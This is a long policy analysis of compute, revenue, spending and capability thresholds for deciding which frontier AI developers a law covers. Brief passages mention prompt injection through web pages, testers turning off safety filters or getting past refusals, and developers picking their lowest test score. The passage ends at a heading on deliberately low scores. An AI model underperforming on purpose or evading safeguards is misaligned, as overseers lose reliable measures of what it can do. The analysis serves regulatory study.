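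Researchers also disagree about what drives the improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of it to the growth of training runs. It extrapolates that two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch from the older LSTM network design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. Both improve efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones, so a small laboratory may see much less than a sixfold gain each year. This does little to keep a threshold of 10^26 operations from becoming outdated, because the threshold applies at the scale where the gains are largest. Ho and colleagues also suggest that compute requirements may fall faster around 10^25 operations than around 10^21, but they lacked the data to test this.

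Whether efficiency gains undermine a compute threshold depends on what the legislature wants to cover. A fixed threshold should keep covering the leading developers' newest models, even as older capabilities come to require less compute than the threshold, because the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But it will miss a growing number of models with a particular dangerous ability, such as giving a novice working instructions for a pathogen, because that ability remains just as dangerous when it takes less compute to train.

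Training compute is no longer reliable even for the first purpose, because the pattern that the Transformer article relied on now has at least one important exception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks, including a set of PhD-level science questions. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier.

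Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold rather than lower it. Cheaper chips and better algorithms allow smaller organisations to reach any given threshold, which makes the law's duties harder to bear and gives the regulator more companies to supervise. Experience may also show that models just above the threshold are fairly harmless, or society may get better at defending itself. A rule that automatically lowered the threshold by a factor of six each year would match one estimate of efficiency gains but would not account for any of these reasons.

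### The count is the same however people use the model

Training compute is also a limited measure of risk because, as Bommasani and colleagues put it, it does not factor in how developers distribute models or how the economy adopts them. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It can keep the model for its own researchers, sell access through its own servers, or publish the parameters for anyone to download. Selling access lets the company watch for abuse and cut off abusers. Once the parameters are public, users can try to train the safeguards away, and the company cannot take the model back. The danger differs greatly between these cases even though the training compute is the same.

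Heim and Koessler go further than the working group. They call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because all three links in their chain from compute to risk are imprecise. On some tasks, performance has worsened as loss improved, though on several of them it recovered at still larger scale. On others, performance appears to jump, partly because testers often count only exactly right answers and so miss gradual progress. The link between capability and risk is even less precise, since it depends on how many people want to do harm, how well prepared the potential victims are, and whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

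Compute can be a mediocre predictor of risk even if each of the three links between them is strong. If each link had a correlation of 0.9, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.73 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Nobody has measured the real correlations, and the last one is probably well below 0.9.

The objection is sound, but it applies to any measure available before release, not only to compute. A capability test run in a laboratory also gives the same result whether ten people or ten million later use the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that capability thresholds are more directly linked to hazards than compute is, but warns that, used alone, they may miss how people use a system after release.

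For many harms, Heim and Koessler would regulate the use directly. They argue that rules against discrimination in hiring should apply to hiring software whatever the size of its model. Rules on copyright and privacy should apply to all general-purpose models, because a small one can infringe them as easily as a large one, and liability for negligence or crime should not depend on compute either. Under their scheme, most AI law would have no compute threshold. The objection therefore matters mainly to a legislature that wants one statute to deal with every kind of AI harm, or to one that cares about the difference between a model on a company's servers and one anyone can download.

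### Computing is moving from training to answering

Bommasani and colleagues add that recent developments have made these problems worse, beginning with the shift of computing from training to inference. Inference means running a finished model to produce an answer. A model can reason at length before it replies, or produce many answers and select the best. Both methods use more computing per question and often give a better result, but neither adds to the training total.

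OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was among the first "reasoning models", which developers train to work this way. Ho and colleagues report that every model to push the frontier of their capability scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They also found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 points a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 points a year afterwards. This acceleration is weak evidence about inference in particular, because it came some months before the first reasoning models, and because the researchers' method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. Better evidence is that a simple projection of the trend up to September 2024 underestimated the following year's models. Ho and colleagues think the spread of reasoning models is the likely reason.

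Updating the threshold cannot fully account for the computing a model uses at inference. A reasoning model's capability depends on how much computing its user is willing to pay for, so the same model can perform at several levels even though its training compute is fixed. A regulator could measure inference compute too, but the amount varies by customer and question, and the developer does not know it before release.

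Arnold and Bernardo replied to this in their comments on the draft. They wrote that more inference does give better results, but that for any fixed amount of inference, a model with more training compute still tends to perform better. Training compute would then remain a good way to rank models. But a threshold compares each model with a fixed number, and if heavy inference lets a model with 3 × 10^25 training operations do what previously took 10^26, the threshold no longer corresponds to the same level of capability. Their reply therefore supports compute as a measure much better than it supports any particular threshold. They accepted this elsewhere in the comments, where they gave inference as one reason to update thresholds.

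### Distillation and synthetic data make the total hard to define

The working group's last objection is that it is unclear which computing to count. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models, and they use distillation to transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one. In both cases, some of the computing that contributed to the new model's abilities was used to train or run other models, and lawmakers have to decide whether to include it in the new model's total.

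Suppose a developer uses 10^26 operations to train a large model, then 10^24 to train a small one on the large model's outputs. If only the small model's own training counts, its total is 10^24, which ignores what it gained from the large model. If the large model's training counts too, the total is 1.01 × 10^26. That puts the small model above SB 53's compute threshold, along with every other small model trained on the large model's outputs, including some that may be quite weak.

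A middle option is to count only the operations used to generate the synthetic text. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, as in the first step of the training formula, so a dense model with 400 billion parameters performs about 8 × 10^24 operations to generate 10 trillion tokens. Including these operations could determine whether a model crosses the EU's threshold. The developer may discard most of the generated text and keep only the best, so the law would have to specify whether the discarded text counts. If the text came from another company's model, the developer may not know how many operations were used to generate it.

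Laws and experts disagree about what to count as training compute. A recital in the EU's AI Act, an explanatory passage that accompanies the binding articles, counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning along with pre-training. Heim and Koessler prefer to count pre-training alone, partly because the scaling laws give no basis for adding the rest. They also cite estimates that work done after pre-training can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, usually at a small fraction of the cost. Even a complete count of the operations would therefore understate such a model's abilities. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* found only two open sets of guidelines on what to include, one from the Frontier Model Forum and a draft from the European Commission.

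Distilled models also cause trouble for researchers. Ho and colleagues left them out of their estimate of efficiency because compute used elsewhere might distort the relationship between a model's own training compute and its capability. A regulator can't leave them out, because it has to decide whether the law covers their developers.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat several of these techniques as gaps in the law. They examine four: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model to train another, expanding a smaller model into a larger one, and using more compute for inference. Each can save training compute while maintaining or improving a model's capabilities. Developers use all four for ordinary commercial reasons, so staying below a threshold is not by itself a sign of evasion. But a developer could also use them to avoid the law,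 and neither Executive Order 14110 nor the AI Act dealt clearly with every case.

Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep compute thresholds but repair them. They recommend counting substantial fine-tuning and adjusting the total when a developer has used one of the other techniques. They admit that current estimates of the compute savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. These corrections would make the threshold track capability more closely, but the law would lose some of the clarity that makes compute attractive, because a company's lawyers would have to apply disputed conversion factors to what had been a fairly simple count.

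This work qualifies Heim and Koessler's view that a compute threshold is hard to circumvent. They see better algorithms as natural progress rather than evasion. The distinction matters for deciding whether to blame the developer, but much less for public safety, because a capable model below the threshold goes unscrutinized either way.

### Hooker's critique and the replies to it

Most of these points had already been made a year before the final report. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who led the research group Cohere For AI, called the compute thresholds that governments had designed by then "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She treated the question as part of an old argument in computer science about whether bigger is always better. She concluded that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain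 and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

Hooker also noted that no model in use in July 2024 met the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore did not address harms from existing systems and was based on a belief about future ones. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Hooker's claim about a changing relationship has held up better. Reasoning models arrived within months of the essay, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still cites Hooker when it lists inference, distillation and cheap fine-tuning as limits on compute thresholds.

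Hooker criticised compute thresholds without asking governments to ignore compute altogether. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a short guide for policymakers based on her essay, suggests that they consider thresholds that change over time, other ways of choosing which models to examine, and clearer rules for counting operations. The guide also warns that thresholds could draw safety staff away from present harms towards speculative ones. This is a disagreement about priorities, which better measurement would not settle.

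Heim and Koessler answered that Hooker had raised relevant challenges but had paid too little attention to what compute thresholds are for. They think a threshold should identify the models that deserve a closer look, but generally should not determine what their developers must finally do. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses 10^25 operations to decide which developers must evaluate their models and assess the risks. Heim and Koessler would let a few precautions depend on compute, such as protection against theft, as long as the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. They compare compute thresholds to the first step in the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological assessments, which check whether the concentration of a contaminant has passed a set level and move to a full study only if it has.

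Heim and Koessler also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, which now looks too confident. A developer could still see the change coming, but reasoning models spread across the whole frontier in about a year, and a state legislature may need most of that time to amend a statute.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives three kinds of threshold different roles. Compute should identify the models that need scrutiny, because it is easy to measure and forecast. Capability tests should then trigger extra safety measures. Direct estimates of risk, such as the chance that a model helps someone carry out a major attack, would in principle be the best basis for a decision, but they are still so unreliable that the paper recommends using them mainly to help choose the capability thresholds. Arnold and Bernardo likewise recommended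 pairing compute with capability evaluations. *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) calls compute "an excellent initial filter".

### What the working group concluded

Bommasani and colleagues head this part of the final report with the claim that cost-level thresholds such as training compute "should not be used alone", but their text is more guarded. They write that compute thresholds, if legislators use them at all, "may function best" as an initial filter to find, with little effort, the developers that may warrant greater scrutiny. They cite both Hooker and Heim and Koessler in support, which is fair, because Hooker differs from Heim and Koessler more in tone than in what they would have a legislature do. They add that compute may still be the best cost-level measure, because dataset size and monetary cost are hard to compare across developers.

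Arnold and Bernardo read the March 2025 draft as favoring compute thresholds, combined with other measures, over thresholds based on the developer. After the public comments, the working group strengthened its criticism of relying on compute alone and added algorithmic efficiency and distillation to the discussion.

The working group's advice leaves open whether a law that imposes only light duties needs a measure besides compute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which the working group cites on other matters, distinguishes rules about process from rules about substance. If passing a compute threshold only means registering with the government, a harmless developer covered by mistake has some extra paperwork, and the government learns much more about who is building what. If it means a ban on releasing the model, a mistake could do much more harm. The paper also suggests that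 compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. Much of what the working group itself recommends, such as disclosure and incident reporting, is closer to registration than to a ban, so the case against using compute alone is weaker for those duties.

A filter also leaves the dangerous models it misses without any closer examination. That examination can only correct the opposite error, by clearing a developer whose model turns out to be harmless. Most of the five objections are about dangerous models that a compute threshold would miss: specialised models, models with more efficient algorithms, models that rely on inference, and models distilled from larger ones. Adding a capability test after the compute threshold would not catch any of these, because their developers would never reach the test.

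A legislature can reach models that a compute threshold would miss in two ways. It can set the threshold low and keep the first duties light, which follows from Heim and Koessler's principle that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. Or it can add a second way into the law that does not depend on compute, as the EU did when it let a scientific panel issue alerts about models below its numerical thresholds. "Not alone" can mean that a model must meet both the compute threshold and another condition, or that meeting either is enough. Requiring both narrows the law and still excludes every model that the compute threshold misses.

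## Would the developer's size, revenue or spending be a better line?

Company size is the most familiar condition a legislature could add to training compute or use in its place, but the working group advised against it. Bommasani and colleagues call generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which showed that a small organisation can build an influential and possibly risky model. They add that leading developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may themselves be small by conventional measures such as headcount. A company-wide measure can also cover huge firms from other industries that are only trying out AI, because it counts the whole business and not just the AI work.

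The working group cautions against "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, by which it clearly means headcount and total revenue. Its advice does not obviously rule out a measure such as yearly spending on AI research, which the most developed proposal for regulating companies uses.

### Testing the objections with figures

DeepSeek's revenue makes it an even better counterexample than it seemed in June 2025. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* puts the company's revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. That implies revenue of about $7 million in 2025, when the working group listed DeepSeek's R1 among the most capable models in the world. A revenue line at SB 53's figure of $500 million, about seventy times that amount,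 would have excluded the company.

The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports that DeepSeek's revenue has since reached a rate of $1 billion a year, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier. Even if DeepSeek earned at that rate from the start of August, it would take in about $417 million over the last five months of 2026, bringing its total for the year to roughly $487 million. A law based on the previous calendar year's revenue could still treat it as a small company in 2027.

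By other measures, DeepSeek is no longer small. An investor close to the company told the Chinese business magazine Caixin that its first outside funding round came to 50 billion yuan (*DeepSeek计划所有部门的规模扩大1倍 融资后大举招聘*, 2026), or about $7.4 billion at the exchange rate implied by The Information's figures. So in 2026 DeepSeek is a counterexample to revenue thresholds, but a much weaker one to thresholds based on a company's overall financial resources.

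Anthropic's accounts show the same delay. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) cites Reuters figures that the company's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, while its spending on computing and infrastructure tripled to $7.33 billion. Those figures imply 2024 revenue of about $380 million and spending of about $2.4 billion. A law that drew the line at $500 million in revenue for the previous year would therefore have classed Anthropic as a small developer throughout 2025, although in 2024 it spent more than six times its revenue on computing and infrastructure.

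That gap closed fast. Anthropic (2025) told investors that its revenue was running at about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025 and over $5 billion by August. Nolan (2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue eventually identifies a lab that sells a lot, but the lab can have a frontier model a year or more before then.

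Headcount would be a worse line. Nolan writes that Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, while press reports said it was seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Anthropic is far too large for the workplace-safety rule for firms with ten or fewer staff, but any headcount line low enough to include it would also include many hospitals, hotel groups and parcel carriers. Headcount also changes for reasons that have little to do with danger. Hale (2026) reports in *Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI* that DeepSeek planned in June 2026 to at least double every department, but this hiring would not change the models it had already released.

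The worry about firms from other industries depends on whether the size test stands alone. A supermarket chain with billions in sales would be over almost any revenue line, but if the law covers only companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the chain is out of scope. SpaceX, a rocket company, now owns xAI, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes, and investors valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion when it went public in June 2026. A line on total revenue alone would have covered SpaceX before it had a frontier lab, and would cover it today whether or not it developed frontier AI.

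### Regulating the company instead of the model

Three weeks after the working group's final report, the Carnegie Endowment published *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) by Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar. They argue that a frontier AI law should mainly regulate the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws need rough proxies but think training compute is the wrong one.

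Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on a defined activity in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. That activity is developing or training advanced models on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of a model that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks roughly as well as a typical person or better. They present this wording as an illustration. A legislature could change the amount, count only spending on computing, or combine the test with others.

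This design avoids most of the working group's complaints. It excludes the supermarket chain, because only spending on AI research counts, and still covers a lab with no sales. Because planned spending also counts, a company can tell from its own budget whether the law will apply before it starts a large training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect only five to ten American firms to be working at the frontier.

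They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. A pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does later, so it makes sense to regulate drugs one at a time. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because attackers keep finding ways around its safeguards or plant instructions in web pages to trick it, and its safety depends on how well the company watches and responds.

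Some of the risks they list do not come from the properties of any particular model. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Or it might quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to catch such problems. Rules about how a company tests or releases a model would not cover any of these risks.

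They also give examples involving internal use. A developer could keep a powerful model to itself and use it to trade on financial markets. The danger would then depend partly on the staff, software and other models working alongside it. Another company might have a highly capable agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, from which it has removed dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that still has that knowledge. Each may be fairly safe alone but dangerous in combination, and a compute threshold might apply only to the agent.

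Their last group of reasons concerns the training run as a unit of measurement. The problems with synthetic data and inference are familiar from the working group's report, but Ball and Ramakrishnan add several more:

- Training runs often crash and restart from a saved copy. The law would have to say whether the repeated work counts twice.
- If models learn continuously while people use them, the line between training a model and running it disappears. Counting all of that work could put a great many models over the threshold.
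- A covered model might discover a much more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Someone would have to decide whether the successor inherits its predecessor's status.
- A system might consist of hundreds of small models working in parallel, none of which comes near the threshold.

A law aimed at companies can avoid having to define where one model ends and the next begins. It could require a covered company to report regularly, rather than for each "new model", on whether it has found dangerous abilities in anything it is training, storing or running. It could also require the company to promptly disclose any major decision likely to greatly increase capability, whatever the company calls the result.

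Much of this argument is about what a law should require rather than which developers it should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise the difference, and note that a statute could apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations and then regulate that developer's security, governance and internal use as a whole. They call this a sensible intermediate step but warn that it keeps some of the drawbacks of a compute trigger. The examples of the stolen training method, the trading model and the sabotage therefore support company-wide duties, but they do little to show that a spending trigger would cover the right companies better than a compute trigger. The case for a spending trigger rests mainly on the counting problems and on capable models that need little training compute, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB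 1047 would almost certainly not have covered.

A spending trigger has its own counting problems. A company may use the same chips to train models at night and answer customers' questions by day, so it has to divide their cost between the two. It also has to decide how much of an engineer's salary counts as research. Accountants handle such questions routinely, which is an advantage, but a company close to the line would have some freedom in answering them.

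Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a company-based trigger to need less updating, because the firms at the frontier and their budgets change much more slowly than the models. They are probably right about which firms are at the frontier, but their claim about budgets is doubtful, given that Anthropic's computing bill tripled in a single year. If such growth spreads, $1 billion will become an ordinary research budget for an AI company, and the trigger will cover firms well behind the leaders. Better algorithms could have the opposite effect and cause the trigger to miss capable developers, since they let a firm that spends far less build a model it once could not have built. Both changes can make a fixed spending threshold outdated, much as they can a fixed compute threshold.

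The paper considers two objections. The first is that a developer could split its research among several companies so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for instance through the common-control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be conspicuous in such a small industry. The second objection, which worries them more, is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, whose developers spend too little to be covered. They concede that their approach might then be inadequate, although still necessary, and say they have no very good answer for the remaining risk. The working group's point about DeepSeek is a specific case of this problem, which a trigger based on AI spending reduces but doesn't eliminate.

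### Combining several measures of size

On the same day, 7 July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed limiting disclosure duties to the largest developers, identified by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test results, revenue and research spending. Its example thresholds were yearly revenue on the order of $100 million, or research or capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as data centres) on the order of $1 billion. Anthropic said it had discussed these numbers internally and invited start-ups to comment.

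A developer would need to meet only one of the two conditions, so the test would cover both a lab with no sales that spends $1 billion a year and a company with high sales and a modest research budget. Anthropic's 2024 revenue would have been enough to cover it, though not under SB 53's higher revenue threshold. DeepSeek's estimated 2025 revenue of $7 million would not have been enough, so it would have been covered only if its research or capital spending came to about $1 billion.

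The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published the following June, set firmer thresholds for a broader set of obligations that includes outside evaluation. It would cover developers that build models using more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's figure, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. The revenue figure is five times the one in the 2025 examples, and the research figure is the same. Counting only "AI-derived" revenue answers the complaint about firms from other industries, but it raises the question of how to count revenue at, say, a search engine that puts AI-written answers above its advertisements.

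A proposed California ballot initiative goes furthest in combining measures. In the version that its proponent, Alexander Oldham, submitted in January 2026, a "frontier AI company" has to satisfy requirements of location, scale and capability, according to the text of Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*. It must do substantial frontier AI research in California, either because the state is its main research location or because it has at least 100 people there working mainly on frontier AI. On scale, it must meet at least two of six tests:

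| Measure | Value to exceed |
|---|---|
| Market valuation, where AI is a substantial part of the business | $10 billion |
| Total capital raised for AI development | $1 billion |
| Yearly spending on AI research and development | $500 million |
| Yearly revenue from AI-enabled products or services | $500 million |
| Training compute | 10^26 operations, unless a new state commission adjusts it |
| Staff worldwide in AI research, development, safety or deployment | 500 |

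The commission would write the standard for the capability requirement. Until it did, a system would meet the requirement if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, passed three of five sets of professional licensing exams, or could work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help.

Because the scale test requires only two of six measures, a low figure on one is unlikely to exclude a large developer. Anthropic's low revenue in 2024 would not have mattered, since it could qualify on others. It now far exceeds several of them. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. But the six measures are not fully independent. A company that raises a few billion dollars from investors will often be valued above $10 billion as a result, so one funding round can satisfy two of them.

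The initiative's purpose also explains why it leans so heavily on wealth. Besides safety, it deals with job losses and concentrated power, and it would make companies reduce those harms or pay for them. A company's ability to pay is relevant to a law like that in a way that it isn't to a rule about testing models for help with weapons. The location requirement, meanwhile, leaves DeepSeek out entirely unless it sets up a large research operation in California, and the text exempts systems whose parameters the developer has published under a fully open licence. (The decision to publish would itself require an assessment first.)

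### How the measures handle hard cases

Most companies are easy to classify by any sensible measure. The measures give different results for borderline companies, as the table below shows. In these examples, each measure would be used alone and set at a level meant to cover today's leading labs.

| Hard case | Revenue | AI research spending | Total computing controlled | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
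| Well-funded lab with no product | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if rented chips count | Probably misses it |
| AI subsidiary of a large firm | Depends on whether the parent's sales count | Catches it if the parent can separate its AI budget | Catches it, but may include chips the parent rents to others | Depends on whether the parent's staff count |
| Open-weight developer abroad | Often misses it | May catch it, but is hard to check | May catch it, but is hard to check | Probably misses it |
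| University | Can sweep it in if all income counts | Usually leaves it out | Usually leaves it out, unless a large shared machine counts | Can sweep it in |

Revenue works poorly for all four. It fits open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, particularly badly because other companies can run those models and keep the revenue. A large university with a hospital may take in billions of dollars a year without training any model near the frontier. Counting the revenue of affiliated companies, as SB 53 does, stops a rich parent company from hiding a lab in a small subsidiary. But it also means that a small AI unit inside a car maker counts as a very large company, so the rule works tolerably only when another test has already established that the unit trains frontier models.

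Unlike revenue or headcount, a line based on total computing would include the chips a company uses for experiments, synthetic data and long chains of reasoning. It would therefore keep up with the move from training to inference better than a count for each model. Ownership would be the wrong criterion, however. Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion over a decade on infrastructure from six partners, Dina reports, including $111.1 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon. A law that counted only the chips a company owned could miss much of that computing. A law that counted all the chips in a company's data centres would attribute the machines Anthropic rents to the companies that supply them. A better measure is the computing that a developer controls and uses for AI, though this is harder to find out than which chips it owns or has in its data centres.

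Research spending handles the cases best, but it is hard to verify. Listed companies publish audited accounts, though not necessarily with a separate line for frontier AI research. Private companies need not publish accounts, and the figures for DeepSeek's revenue come from unnamed people who know its finances. A California official would find it even harder to check how a private company in China divides its research budget. Compute is not much easier to verify there, but outsiders can roughly estimate it when a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data.

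### Finding dangerous developers and sparing small ones

A legislature may use company size to find the developers whose models are dangerous. Or it may find them by another measure, such as training compute, and then use size to exempt those that would struggle to comply. The working group's objection applies mainly to the first use. DeepSeek's R1 was influential when the company had almost no revenue, so a revenue test would have missed it. Bommasani and colleagues themselves accept that a headcount or revenue threshold may be appropriate when the aim is to protect start-ups.

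Their objection still applies in the second case. A revenue exemption releases firms that have powerful models but little revenue, and it does not make their models any safer. Here, though, the legislature has chosen to accept this risk in return for a lighter burden. It can limit the risk with tiered duties of the kind Arnold and colleagues recommend, perhaps by exempting these firms from a yearly outside audit but not from reporting serious accidents.

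A separate exemption for small companies may help few of them, because the cost of large training runs already keeps most small developers below a high compute threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, and a company that can pay for that can presumably also pay someone to write and publish a safety policy.

Revenue is a questionable measure even of whether a firm can afford to comply. Anthropic in 2024 and DeepSeek in 2026 both had money to spend that their sales did not reflect. An exemption for firms with few resources would work better if it required both low revenue and low research spending, as Anthropic's "or" in effect does. The level of the spending line also matters, because a developer could buy fourteen training runs at $70 million each and stay just under $1 billion. For duties as light as publishing a policy or reporting an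 accident, a $1 billion line would exempt companies that don't need an exemption.

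## Could risk evaluations or real-world reach decide who is covered?

A company's accounts show what it can afford, but they are weak evidence of what its models can do or how many people rely on them. A law could instead use direct measures of capability and reach. Bommasani and colleagues think both are promising, but they hesitate because, they write, AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. They hope that companies' safety frameworks and government testing institutes will eventually supply standards that a law could use. Almost eighteen months later, those standards are still not firm enough to be the sole basis for deciding which developers a law covers.

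### What a capability test would have to specify

Suppose a legislature wants to cover any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Testers can't ask amateurs to make one, so the regulator needs substitute tasks, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure has failed, or a trial in which novices attempt a harmless procedure with and without the model. The regulator then has to choose the score at which a model is covered. It also has to specify how many attempts the testers get, which tools they may use, and which version of the model they test, since a version with safeguards may refuse a question it could answer. Someone has to run the test by a fixed date, and someone has to decide how to treat a model that scores just below the threshold. A major update to the model could make the result obsolete.

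The pass mark is probably the hardest of these choices. Koessler and colleagues suggest deriving it from a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries have such limits. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

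With a limit like that, analysts can build a risk model, which traces the path from an ability to a harm, and look for the level of ability at which the risk passes the limit. To take invented numbers, suppose a state will accept one extra chance in 10,000 each year that an AI model helps someone obtain a biological weapon, and that ten people a year seriously try:

10 attempts × added chance per attempt = 1/10,000

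added chance per attempt = 1/100,000

The pass mark would then be the score at which a model raises an amateur's chance of success by one in 100,000, or by one in a million if a hundred people try. Nobody knows how many people try, and no laboratory trial could detect a change that small, so experts would have to guess which test score corresponds to it. Koessler and colleagues also say that a risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, which is another reason not to let it determine the pass mark.

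They also classify capability and risk thresholds as "risk acceptance criteria", meaning conditions under which an organisation will accept a risk. They exclude compute thresholds from this category because those only identify models for a closer look.

If a law used a capability test to decide whom it covers, the role that Koessler and colleagues assign to compute, a developer would have to run the test to find out whether it was covered. Some rule would therefore have to require the test beforehand. That rule could apply to every developer of a foundation model, which is the burden a threshold is supposed to prevent, or it could use a simpler measure, most obviously compute, to select the developers who must test.

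In its chapter on incident reporting, the working group suggests a use of testing that avoids this problem. A developer that tests enough before release and publishes a summary could be exempt from some mandatory reports. The law would already cover that developer by some other measure, and testing would affect only how much it has to report.

### Why the same model can get different scores

The result of a risk evaluation depends heavily on how much effort the testers make, including how many attempts they allow the model. A model that solves a task on one attempt in ten has an expected score of 10% if the testers allow one attempt. If they allow ten independent attempts and give credit for any success, its expected score is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A law that covered models scoring at least 50% would therefore cover this model under the second procedure but not the first. Allowing ten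 attempts is more realistic for finding software flaws, where an attacker can check each result and try again with little effort. It is less realistic for biology, where a failed attempt may take weeks in a laboratory.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much agents' test scores can depend on preparation. It compares six ways of predicting benchmark scores, some directly from training compute or release date and others through an intermediate measure of general ability, and checks them against past results from 38 models. It then forecasts that at the start of 2026 an agent with little special preparation would solve 54% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, while the best-prepared agents would solve 87%. These forecasts are about coding, so they are only indirect evidence about tests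 for weapons, but a 33-point gap would be larger than most disagreements about where to set a pass mark.

Good forecasts would also help with determination time, because a developer could estimate its model's score before training. But these methods predict the field's general progress much more readily than the result of one company's next training run, which is what a legal duty would depend on.

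Even the developers' own comparisons mix different levels of effort. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of figures that Anthropic released in December, notes that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one. A regulator could not use such a comparison to rank the two companies, though it is a reasonable way for Anthropic to track its own progress.

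Outside testers often have less access to a model than its developer does. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, about a model from 2024, inferred that the UK's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested it, had only shallow access, and that Anthropic had not shared its techniques for getting past refusals. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn down or switch off its safety filters. When a model refuses a task, a tester can't tell whether it is able to do it, and users with more time may find what the tester missed. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to embedded evaluators, outside auditors with access similar to an employee's. If that works, it will solve much of the access problem at those two companies.

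Chance also affects the result. If a model solves 55% of a certain kind of task on average, sampling error alone will put its score below a 50% pass mark on a 100-task test about 13% of the time. A developer that could run the test three times on fresh tasks and report the lowest score would fall below the mark about a third of the time. A regulator can fix this by requiring more tasks and banning developers from choosing among results, but only if it knows how many times the developer ran the test.

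Good tests also quickly become too easy for the best models. On one benchmark described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems reproduced results about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. The piece also cites METR, an independent evaluator, which found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. *My picture of the present in AI* likewise calls METR's older benchmark mostly saturated. A saturated test can still show that a model is above a low pass mark, but it can't separate the leading models from those a year behind, which is a problem for a law meant to cover only the frontier.

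### Deliberately low scores

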